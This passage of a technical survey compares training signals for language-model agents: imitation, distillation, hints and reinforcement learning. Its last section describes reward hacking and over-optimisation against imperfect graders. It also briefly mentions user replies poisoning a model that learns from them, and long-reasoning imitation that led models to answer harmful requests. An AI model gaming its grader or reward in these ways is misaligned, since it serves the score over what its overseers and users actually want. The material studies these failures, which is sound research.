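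Training still imitates recorded actions, but the agent now determines which situations the recordings cover. DAgger's guarantee is that the loop finds an agent that meets the linear bound $uT\varepsilon$, in which $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the teacher then takes over. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the lowest average loss that any single policy could achieve on the situations from all $N$ rounds. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies satisfies

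$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $J$ is now expected total cost and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with the length of the task. A new policy may do badly in situations it hasn't met before, but those situations join the training data, so over many rounds fewer of them are new.

The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. The bound is also useful only if $\varepsilon_N$ is small, which requires a policy that can match the teacher in every state the agents visited. If the teacher relies on information the agent can't see, such a policy may not exist.

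Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart race, an imitator kept falling off the track however many laps of human driving it trained on, because the laps were nearly identical and showed no recoveries. With DAgger and one lap per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from further away. DAgger collected labels for the positions where it got stuck, and later policies learned to get free.

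### A teacher's probability for every token

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. The model in training, called the student, writes an attempt. A stronger model reads the attempt and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training then minimises the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}) - \log\pi_T(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})\right].$$

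Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $x_{\le t}$ is the text so far. If the student gives a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the token gets a penalty of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$.

In an example from Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, the student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text. The teacher's penalties therefore help with credit assignment, although they measure disagreement with the teacher rather than error.

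The developers of the Qwen3 models compared this method with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from a student that had already copied a teacher's answers, which is ordinary distillation. Thinking Machines reproduces their results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| Training | Score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
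| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

The competition has 30 problems, so the 7-point lead is about two problems. The tenfold difference in computation is more impressive. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise a student's score from 60% to 70%. It estimates that ordinary distillation would have needed 9 times as much computation, or 30 times if producing the teacher's answers is included. Both ratios rely on extrapolating the ordinary method's progress from 400,000 examples to 2 million.

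A more controlled comparison with GRPO was much less favourable to distillation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, counted every arithmetic operation in training. GRPO needs about 10 operations per student parameter for each token, and distillation adds 2 per teacher parameter. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, distillation therefore needs nearly five times as many operations per token as GRPO. On programming problems, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 46.4% with GRPO after 0.6 billion billion operations. Distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 36.7% after 45.7 billion billion operations, and distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 28.7% after 68.7 billion billion. GRPO did better on the training domain even when the student had almost never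 solved the problems and the teacher usually could, which is where a teacher ought to help most.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured compute. A teacher can score a whole attempt in parallel, so scoring takes less GPU time than one would expect from the number of operations. The number of attempts per problem also matters. When Liu and colleagues cut it from eight to one, distillation from an outside teacher beat GRPO on mathematics, though not on code or on a mixture of subjects.

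The choice of teacher made a larger difference. When the teacher was a copy of the student that had already trained with GRPO, the student matched its 33.9% on mathematics with a fiftieth of the computation GRPO had used. This fits the two conditions for success in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, that the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and that the teacher has abilities the student lacks. Counting the teacher's GRPO training, the method saves no computation on a single subject, but it can when merging specialists. Liu and colleagues trained one copy on mathematics and another on code, then distilled both into one student. The whole process took 42% less computation than GRPO needed to reach the same average score on both subjects together.

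### Turning a hint into a target

A correction in words is often available even when a stronger teacher isn't. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the total in a budget file, and the agent overwrites a number without reading the file. The user replies, "You should have checked the file first." A language model can usually follow this advice when it is part of the input. Self-distillation from hints trains the model to behave the same way without the advice.

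The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher reads the original situation plus the hint "check the file first", while the student reads only the original situation. The teacher only has to give probabilities for the decision the student already faced, so it doesn't have to make a new attempt. The table treats each action as a single token, and its probabilities are invented.

| First action | Without the hint | With the hint | Push from the hint | Push from a reward of −1 for editing |
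|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the file | 0.70 | 0.15 | −0.55 | −0.30 |
| Read the file | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Ask the user | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 |

A push is the direction in which training moves an action's score in the model's output layer. For the hint, the push is the teacher's probability minus the student's. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) derives this for the forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's choices instead of the student's. Reverse KL gives slightly different numbers but moves the scores for editing and reading in the same directions.

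The reward of −1 makes editing less likely by lowering its score, and the amount removed is split between reading and asking in proportion to their current probabilities. The reward contains no information about which of those two would have been better. The hint raises the score for reading the file and lowers the other two scores by the same total amount.

### OpenClaw-RL

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both scores and corrections to train OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people use it. After each action, a judge model reads the user's reply or the tool's output and scores the action +1, 0 or −1. If the reply also contains a usable correction, the judge rewrites the correction as a short hint. A reply like "thanks, looks good" supplies a score but no hint. Training adds a GRPO-style loss based on the score to a distillation loss based on the hint.

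The test used three simulated users: a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, an assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a schoolteacher who wanted friendly comments. The table shows how many sessions a 4-billion-parameter model needed before its first response met the user's preference three times in a row. Mem0 is a memory system that stores notes and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

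| Method | Three users sharing a model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Adding hints to scores saved about four to six sessions, but using hints alone took longest, probably because many replies contain no correction. With a separate model for each user, the combined method was no faster than keeping notes. The preferences, such as avoiding bold type or writing at least 100 tokens, were also easy to check from the surface of the text, so the experiment provides little evidence about corrections to harder decisions.

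### Counterfactual Distillation

Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Distillation*, have the agent write its own hints. At regular intervals, or after a failure, the agent reviews its attempt, picks a step that went wrong and writes advice for it. Software returns the environment to that step, and the agent chooses a new action $a'$ with the advice $e$ in its input. Training then removes the advice and minimises

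$$L_{\text{cf}}(\theta) = -\sum \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid h),$$

where $h$ is the original history. This is the imitation loss, with the agent's revised action as the target. A second loss rehearses successful attempts so that the agent keeps its existing skills. Early experience's reflections, by contrast, train the agent to write out reasons for an expert's action.

Ge and colleagues started from agents that had already trained with GRPO. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

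| Environment | One attempt, GRPO | One attempt, with the new method | Any success in 128, GRPO | Any success in 128, with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 67.5% | 66.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| ALFWorld | 69.5% | 67.5% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 27.9% | 57.3% | 62.0% |
| Sokoban | 58.2% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 78.4% |

The method mainly widened the range of tasks the agent could solve at least occasionally. It clearly improved single attempts only on Sokoban. Early experience followed by GRPO did worse on the 128-attempt measure in all four environments, but better on single attempts in ALFWorld.

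The new method also had extra training, but Ge and colleagues estimate that it used only about as much data as 10 GRPO steps. Running GRPO for another 100 to 150 steps instead raised single-attempt success to 71.2% on WebShop and 70.7% on Sokoban, above the new method's results in the table. Alternating GRPO with the new method worked best, reaching 74.3% on WebShop and 78.7% on Sokoban.

Training on the same revised actions without removing the advice from the input lowered the 128-attempt score from 89.2% to 84.8% on WebShop and from 78.4% to 72.0% on Sokoban. An agent that learns to follow advice gains less when it has to act without any. Like several earlier methods, this one needs an environment that can return to a previous step.

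### Composer 2.5

Cursor uses hints to correct single mistakes in very long attempts. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets the error "Tool not found" and carries on with hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely affects the final reward, so reward training does little to discourage it. Cursor inserts a hint listing the available tools just before the bad call, which makes the model less likely to choose the nonexistent tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Cursor then trains the model to match these new probabilities on that turn alone, while the ordinary reward still applies to the whole attempt. Cursor also used the method to correct the model's coding style and communication.

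TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) attributes the model's success to self-distillation, but Cursor has published no result that isolates the technique's effect. Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, which could account for much of the improvement.

### Wrong hints and hints that reveal too much

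The distillation loss doesn't check whether a hint is right. If the user overlooked that the agent had already read the budget file, the hint would teach the agent to read files twice. OpenClaw-RL writes three candidate hints and keeps the one under which the teacher's most likely tokens overlap most with the student's. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, picking a candidate at random instead raised the average number of sessions from 12.5 to 16.1, slightly worse than the 15.8 for scores alone. The overlap test favours hints the model can easily absorb, but these can still be false. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading or malicious replies could poison a model that learns from its users, and that the model may store private information about them.

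A correct hint can also do harm. Suppose the hint is "the total is in row 14". The teacher goes straight to row 14, but the student can't see the hint and has no reason to choose that row. If the total is in row 14 in half of the files and row 20 in the other half, the student best matches the teacher by choosing each row half the time. It then edits the wrong row in half of the files, even though searching for the word "total" would have worked in all of them. The hint "check the file first" avoids this problem because the student can always check.

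Robert and Qader trace this distinction to robotics. In one project they describe, a driving agent that could see the exact layout of a scene taught a student agent that had only a camera. This worked because the student could recover the layout from the image. When a student can't recover the teacher's information, copying the teacher can produce a provably poor policy.

Reasoning models show a subtler form of the problem. A teacher that has seen the answer doesn't hesitate, so it gives low probabilities to words like "wait" and "maybe", which often precede a change of approach. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that students can lose these expressions of uncertainty, and Robert and Qader cite a study in which scores fell by up to 17%. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*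 (2026) tested the effect of removing the hesitation by fine-tuning four models on 800 of their own solutions, written without expressions of uncertainty. All four got worse on AIME 2024, and the strongest fell from 50% to 30%.

More limited hints seem to work better. In one comparison that Robert and Qader review, a critique that rewrote only the student's incorrect steps beat the full reference solution by 5.3 points. In another, which used a stronger model as the teacher, the score was 63.0 with no hint, 59.5 when the teacher was shown the final answer, and 71.3 with hints about the steps.

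However, a hint's content may not explain all of its effect. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), showing the teacher a solution to an unrelated problem worked better than showing it the correct answer to the actual problem. Robert and Qader list empty or random hints among the controls needed to tell a real effect from an artefact. The published OpenClaw-RL and Counterfactual Distillation comparisons don't include an irrelevant hint, so some of the reported gains could come from the extra training or from adding any text to the teacher's input.

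## Which signals beat paired supervision, and under what conditions?

Without a control, such as an irrelevant hint, it is hard to tell why a training method worked. This is especially true of comparisons with paired supervision, because changing the signal usually changes other things too. Suppose one flight-booking agent imitates 1,000 recordings and succeeds 60% of the time. Another starts from that agent, makes 50,000 attempts with an outcome reward and succeeds 75% of the time. The extra 15 percentage points could come from the reward, the practice or the additional computation.

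A fair comparison would hold five things equal:

- the starting model, since a reward can reinforce only successes that the model sometimes produces;
- the training tasks, with a test that includes tasks new to both agents;
- expert labour, whether people spend it on recording demonstrations, labelling attempts or writing a verifier;
- interactions with the environment, which can cost more than computation on a live website or a real robot;
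- compute, including whatever a teacher model used to produce the demonstrations.

A fair comparison also requires tuning both methods equally carefully. In the RWML paper's reproduction of early experience, a stronger imitation baseline removed most of the method's advantage on ALFWorld. No study can equalise everything, because imitation needs demonstrations but no practice, while reward training often needs practice but no demonstrations. The most useful studies fix a total budget and let each method divide it differently.

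The two training formulas differ less than the data they use. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write imitation as a special case of reinforcement learning. For a recorded response $y^\star$ to an input $x$, the imitation gradient is

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{y=y^\star\}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

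Paired supervision is a policy gradient whose reward is zero for everything except an exact copy of the recorded output. The reward for a copy is one divided by the probability the model gave it, so it is 2 when that probability is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.01.

### New rules for a familiar task

The claim that imitation memorises while reinforcement learning generalises comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model by imitation, then continued training one copy by imitation and another using PPO with a verifier's reward. Both copies used the same amount of computation.

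In one task, the model combines the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, it follows a route through city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt states the rules each time. Further tests keep the rules the same and change what the model sees.

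| Change from training to test | Shared starting point | After more imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, route described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, route shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
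| Cities around the world instead of New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reward training did better in all six tests, but the sizes of the gaps need careful interpretation. The two rows on directions measure single steps, not completed routes. A model that has learned to write only "north" or "southeast" can't give a valid answer when the rules require "left", so the fall to 1.3% probably reflects its output format more than a loss of spatial understanding. When the card values changed, the reward-trained model still failed about 85% of the time.

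The model trained on rewards also practiced revising its answers after reading the verifier's responses. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one check per attempt, reward training improved performance on the text card game under new values by 0.48 percentage points. With ten checks and the same computation, the gain was 5.99 points. Some of the advantage therefore comes from learning to use feedback over several tries.

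Reward training also depended on the first round of imitation. Without it, every run on the card game failed because the original model wrote long, rambling responses from which the verifier couldn't extract an answer. Too much imitation was also harmful. When Chu and colleagues started reward training with a model that had overfitted to one set of rules during imitation, the training did not restore its performance under the other set.

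### Longer reasoning and longer training

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that Chu and colleagues' imitation data contained no long written reasoning. Ren and Wang's team trained models to imitate 20,480 long solutions to mathematics problems, written by a larger model and filtered by software to keep only those with correct answers. They tested the models on mathematics and other subjects.

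After one pass through the data, Ren and colleagues saw the familiar pattern of mathematics improving a lot while other abilities improved little or got worse. When they continued for eight passes, scores in other subjects typically fell at first, then recovered and ended above their starting level. The table shows the final scores for a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Solutions the model imitated | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
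|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Mathematics of lower quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| A simple arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The 9-point gain in science presumably comes from habits such as checking a result and abandoning an approach that isn't working, since an arithmetic game contains no science. Smaller models given the same long-reasoning data improved little or got worse, and tended to write longer answers without reasoning better.

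Repetition mattered more than variety. With the same number of training steps, a model that saw 2,500 examples eight times scored 59.9% in science, while one that saw 20,000 examples once scored 46.8%. A comparison that stops after one pass can therefore underestimate how well imitation works. Overtraining appeared clearly only with a high learning rate that never declined over 16 passes. Imitating long reasoning also made the models less safe, because they learned to reason their way to answering harmful requests.

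These results show that imitation can do more than memorise, but not that it transfers as well as reward training, since Ren and colleagues trained no model on rewards. Results were similar when the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which acquired much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning, so a model trained by imitation may learn skills that were first produced by rewards. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites evidence that small models sometimes reason better after imitating a stronger model than after training on rewards themselves. It proposes better filtering of the training data to help imitation generalise.

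### Changes inside the model

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares imitation with reward training from the same starting point on identical data. Imitation raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 26.0% to 68.4%, and reward training raised it to 77.0%. On school science questions, imitation lowered the model's score from 78.5% to 51.8%, while reward training raised it to 89.5%. On common-sense questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after imitation, but only to 76.1% after reward training.

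To find out what had changed, they used a crosscoder, a network that describes the internal activity of several models with one shared list of features. Each feature is a recurring pattern of activity. If it contributes an amount $w_0$ to the original model and $w_1$ to the trained one, its specificity is

$$\frac{w_1}{w_0 + w_1}.$$

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means almost only the trained model uses it. For example, if the trained model contributes 3 and the other model contributes 1, the value is 0.75. Most features stayed near 0.5 under both methods. Imitation quickly added many specialised features and then changed little, whereas reward training made smaller changes throughout the run.

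Shi and colleagues then looked at questions that the original model got wrong and the reward-trained model got right. A small set of features was more active in the reward-trained model across all the tasks. Switching these features off lowered the reward-trained model's scores, and strengthening them in the original model raised its scores, even on tasks that weren't used to choose the features.

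The interventions are good evidence that the features affect performance, but a longer or better imitation run might strengthen those features too. The models are also close in size to those in which Ren and colleagues found weak transfer from imitation. Even with identical data, the two models get different information, because the imitator copies a teacher's whole line of reasoning while the reward-trained model learns only whether its answer was right. A stronger test would repeat the experiment with a larger model and the eight-pass schedule.

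The content of the reward affects transfer as well. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) trained four models to find the best explanation for incomplete evidence. One version was rewarded only for correct answers. Another was also rewarded for covering all the evidence and for reasoning from it to the explanation. On 11 new tasks, the version with the extra rewards scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. The study did not include an imitation-trained model for comparison.

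### From one environment to another

An agent in a new environment faces new commands and new kinds of observation. Xi and colleagues trained each agent with GRPO in one of five environments and tested it in all five. Training on WebShop raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score there from 15.3% to 87.9%, but raised its scores in the other four environments by only 6.3 points on average. Averaged over all five training environments, the gain in the other four was 3.3 points for this model and 3.4 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

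Skills transferred between environments that had something in common. After the 7-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine, its WebShop score rose from 28.6% to 47.1% without any shopping practice. It had learned to search for the key details instead of pasting in the whole request, as it tended to do before training.

Training in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the yellow ball", had the opposite effect. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score in the other environments fell by 3.2 points because its WebShop score dropped from 28.6% to 10.3%. Its average in the remaining three rose by 1.8 points. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to rely on this list.

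Transfer within an environment was much stronger. Training only on the easier WebShop tasks raised the same model's score on the harder ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Agents trained in several environments, one after another, usually kept what they had learned. An agent that trained on WebShop and then on a crafting game scored 86.3% on WebShop, down from 86.5% before the second stage. It scored 82.5% in the crafting game, slightly better than an agent trained only there. Exceptions included an agent that trained on household tasks first and then reached only 75.6% in BabyAI, compared with 88.8% for an agent trained only in BabyAI.

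Xi and colleagues didn't train any agents by imitation, so their study can't show which method transfers better. It does limit how far we can extend Chu and colleagues' result, because an agent can cope with altered rules in a familiar task and still gain very little in an unfamiliar environment.

### When to switch from demonstrations to rewards

Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, treat demonstrations and rewards as two uses of a single compute budget. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student model to imitate the successful attempts of a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher. At various points in this training, they copied the student and switched the copy to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The compute counted for demonstrations includes the teacher's failed attempts, which the researchers discarded.

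The web tasks come from MiniWoB++, which has 30 tasks of about two to five steps each, and WorkArena, which has 33 office tasks of about three to ten steps each. In the table, "familiar" tasks are ones the student practised, but with new details, such as a different item to order.

| Model | MiniWoB++, familiar | MiniWoB++, new | WorkArena, familiar | WorkArena, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
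| Rewards only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Imitation only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

Imitation clearly beat reward training from scratch. Reward training alone achieved nothing on familiar WorkArena tasks because successes were too rare. Combining the two worked best in every column, although its 2.4-point lead on new WorkArena tasks is within the margin of error. Agents trained with both still never solved 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks.

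The order of the training signals also mattered. On new MiniWoB++ tasks, students trained only by imitation needed about 11 billion billion operations to reach their best score. Students that switched from imitation to rewards matched that score after about 6 billion billion operations, roughly 45% fewer. The best time to switch was early, but after the student had learned some basics from the teacher.

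This test is fairer than most because both methods use the same student model and tasks, and the training compute is fully reported for both. But it compares good runs rather than typical ones. The imitation run was in the top tenth of those the researchers tried, so they compared it with the best two of ten reward runs. The compute saving also excludes the search for good settings, which covered 1,370 configurations.

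Those settings depended on how much imitation came first. Showing the agent its error messages helped when it hadn't been trained on demonstrations, but not when it had, probably because imitation had already removed the common errors. Concentrating on moderately difficult tasks also helped only without demonstrations. A laboratory that copied settings from one starting point to another could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which signal was better. Vattikonda and colleagues caution that the balance may differ for larger models.

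### When judging is easier than doing

Training a reward model on preference comparisons and then using reinforcement learning often works better than fitting the policy to the comparisons directly, as DPO does. This is odd, because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions both methods produce the same policy.

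The proof is short if the reward models can represent exactly the same functions as the policies:

1. Direct training scores a response $y$ by its log-probability, $\log\pi(y)$, and finds the policy $\hat\pi$ whose scores best fit the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Reward-model training searches the same set of functions with the same loss, so it finds the reward $\hat r(y) = \log\hat\pi(y)$.
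3. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average reward plus a bonus for randomness. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r(y)}$, which equals $\hat\pi(y)$.

These probabilities already sum to 1, so reinforcement learning returns the same policy that direct training found. A second theorem covers DPO with a reference policy, if the model can represent the best policy. Both results assume perfect optimisation.

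Like the derivation of DPO, they assume that an action's result is always certain, so they omit what an agent learns from practice about how a website responds.

A related theorem shows that, with a suitable loss, treating every recorded demonstration as better than a response the model has just written adds nothing on average to ordinary imitation. The extra term is a policy gradient with the same reward for every response, so it averages zero, as a baseline term does.

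In practice, the two routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained language models to summarise texts with and without a reward model, using the same human comparisons, starting model and optimiser. In the reward-model version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model scored them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. This version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher.

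Several explanations for the benefit fit the evidence poorly. Both versions took the same number of training steps and had the same penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Nearly tripling the number of texts made almost no difference, so the benefit doesn't seem to come simply from having more examples. A reward model still helped when all the comparisons came from one narrow source.

The remaining explanation is that a good judge can be simpler than a good policy. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a route reached the exit without passing through a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every junction. Researchers call this difference in difficulty a generation-verification gap. If training finds simple judges from less data, reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that do well according to a simple judge, rather than every policy the model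 could represent.

Two findings support this account for summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good as large ones at choosing among its summaries. Reward models also predicted people's choices better than policies trained on the same comparisons did.

Swamy and colleagues then removed the gap in complexity between writing and judging in two ways. In the first test, summaries were only two words long, so writing was hardly more complex than judging, and the reward model's advantage shrank to about 1 point. In the second, the score counted words that matched a reference summary in the right order, and the advantage disappeared. A perfect judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it.

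Both outcomes fit the theory's prediction, but they could have other explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve, and a reward model may be bad at estimating overlap with a reference it can't see. The theory also predicts that the advantage will disappear with enough comparisons, but it stayed roughly constant over the amounts tested. The theory predicts a larger benefit from reward models for agents with long tasks, but these experiments did not test that.

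Being able to judge outcomes easily also doesn't help an agent find good ones. Swamy's thesis models a task as a tree in which the agent turns left or right at each of $H$ steps, so there are $2^H$ possible outcomes. With 30 steps, that is over a billion. It may be simple to check whether a WorkArena order went through, but the student learned almost nothing there from rewards alone.

### Direct comparisons across signals

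The table adds results for other signals and includes several cases where imitation wins or ties.

| Alternative to imitation alone | Test | Result | Main inequality besides the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards only, Vattikonda and colleagues | New MiniWoB++ tasks | Imitation wins, 56.7% to 43.5% | Only the imitator had a teacher |
| Outcome rewards, Uesato and colleagues | Wrong answers in school mathematics | Near tie, 22.3% for imitation and 23.5% for rewards | Imitation used far more human input |
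| Human or simulated comparisons added to demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues | Nine Atari games | Comparisons win on seven | Extra practice and labels |
| Rubric rewards after imitation, Mei and colleagues | ResearchQA | Rubrics win, 73.7 to 69.9 | Five more passes over the prompts |
| Prediction before imitation, Zhang and colleagues | WebShop, 8B model | Prediction wins, 58.6% to 47.3% | Extra trials in the environment |
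| The same method in the RWML researchers' reproduction | ALFWorld, 7B model | Near tie, 83.1% to 82.5% | Extra trials in the environment |
| RWML, then task rewards | τ² Bench | Tie at 43.7% | Practice in place of a larger model's recordings |
| Planning with a world model, Zholus and colleagues | Robot picks up and places an object | Imitation (π0.5) wins, 53% to 27% | Different data, and a picture in place of an instruction |

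Most of the wins over paired supervision come from methods that add a signal to demonstrations. Replacing demonstrations is harder, and it works best when the agent already succeeds sometimes or can learn from feedback that doesn't depend on success. For example, ECHO's prediction of terminal output nearly replaced 15,000 demonstrations on two of its three tests. Jiang and colleagues find that published applications increasingly combine imitation with reinforcement learning.

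Few of these comparisons include the cost of expert labour, which could reverse the ranking. Demonstrations cost little when a stronger model can record them, as in the web-agent study. But people would need 75,000 hours to record 15,000 demonstrations of banking tasks that take five hours each. For such work, a signal that performs only as well as imitation could still be the better choice if writing a reliable verifier took less time.

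## What unintended behaviour do these signals teach?

Success rates also leave out the habits an agent picks up while learning to succeed. Training on a score reinforces anything that raises it, including behaviour the designers didn't want. Earning a high score through such behaviour is called reward hacking. For example, a simulated bicycle rode in circles to collect progress rewards. Signals without a reward can also teach unwanted behaviour. In ECHO, a heavily weighted prediction loss led to predictable but useless attempts.

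### How a longer search finds the grader's mistakes

Suppose an agent writes several holiday itineraries, and a grader scores them and picks the highest. In 99 of 100 itineraries, the true quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, and the grader scores it correctly. The other one includes a train connection that nobody could make. The grader doesn't check connections, and the lack of a wait between trains makes the trip look so quick that the grader gives it 100. Its true quality is 0, because the traveller ends up stranded.

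With $n$ itineraries, the winner is sound only if all $n$ are sound, which has probability $0.99^n$. The best of $n$ sound itineraries has an average quality of $100n/(n+1)$.

| Itineraries compared | Chance that an impossible one wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3% | 75.7 | 72.8 |
| 10 | 10% | 91.8 | 82.2 |
| 30 | 26% | 97.6 | 71.6 |
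| 100 | 63% | 99.6 | 36.2 |
| 300 | 95% | 100.0 | 4.9 |

The grader judges 99% of itineraries correctly, and it is very useful for choosing among up to about ten attempts. With more attempts, the chosen itinerary's score keeps rising while its quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning selects in a similar way, by making high-scoring attempts more likely.

### The measured curve

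Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and used the 6-billion-parameter model to measure the true reward.

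Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. When the small reward model chose the best of $n$ responses, the gain in true reward followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors reduce it. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the second $d$, so the true reward falls more gradually as the policy moves away.

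Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimization, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy didn't make overoptimization worse. Training directly on comparisons, as DPO does, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward.

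A fall requires errors concentrated among the highest scores, like the impossible connections. Random errors mostly slow learning and don't explain the fall by themselves. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, an attempt that scores 10 points higher is still 5 points better on average.

A September 2026 study tests part of this pattern with a much larger judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. In a simplified model where the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution, they prove that

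$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

$K$ is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, and $p$ is the share of responses that suit a given request. The data limit holds because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest, and the best of $m$ independent draws from a normal distribution lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average.

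Small improvements therefore require many more comparisons. With $p = 0.5$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the ceiling by only 41%.

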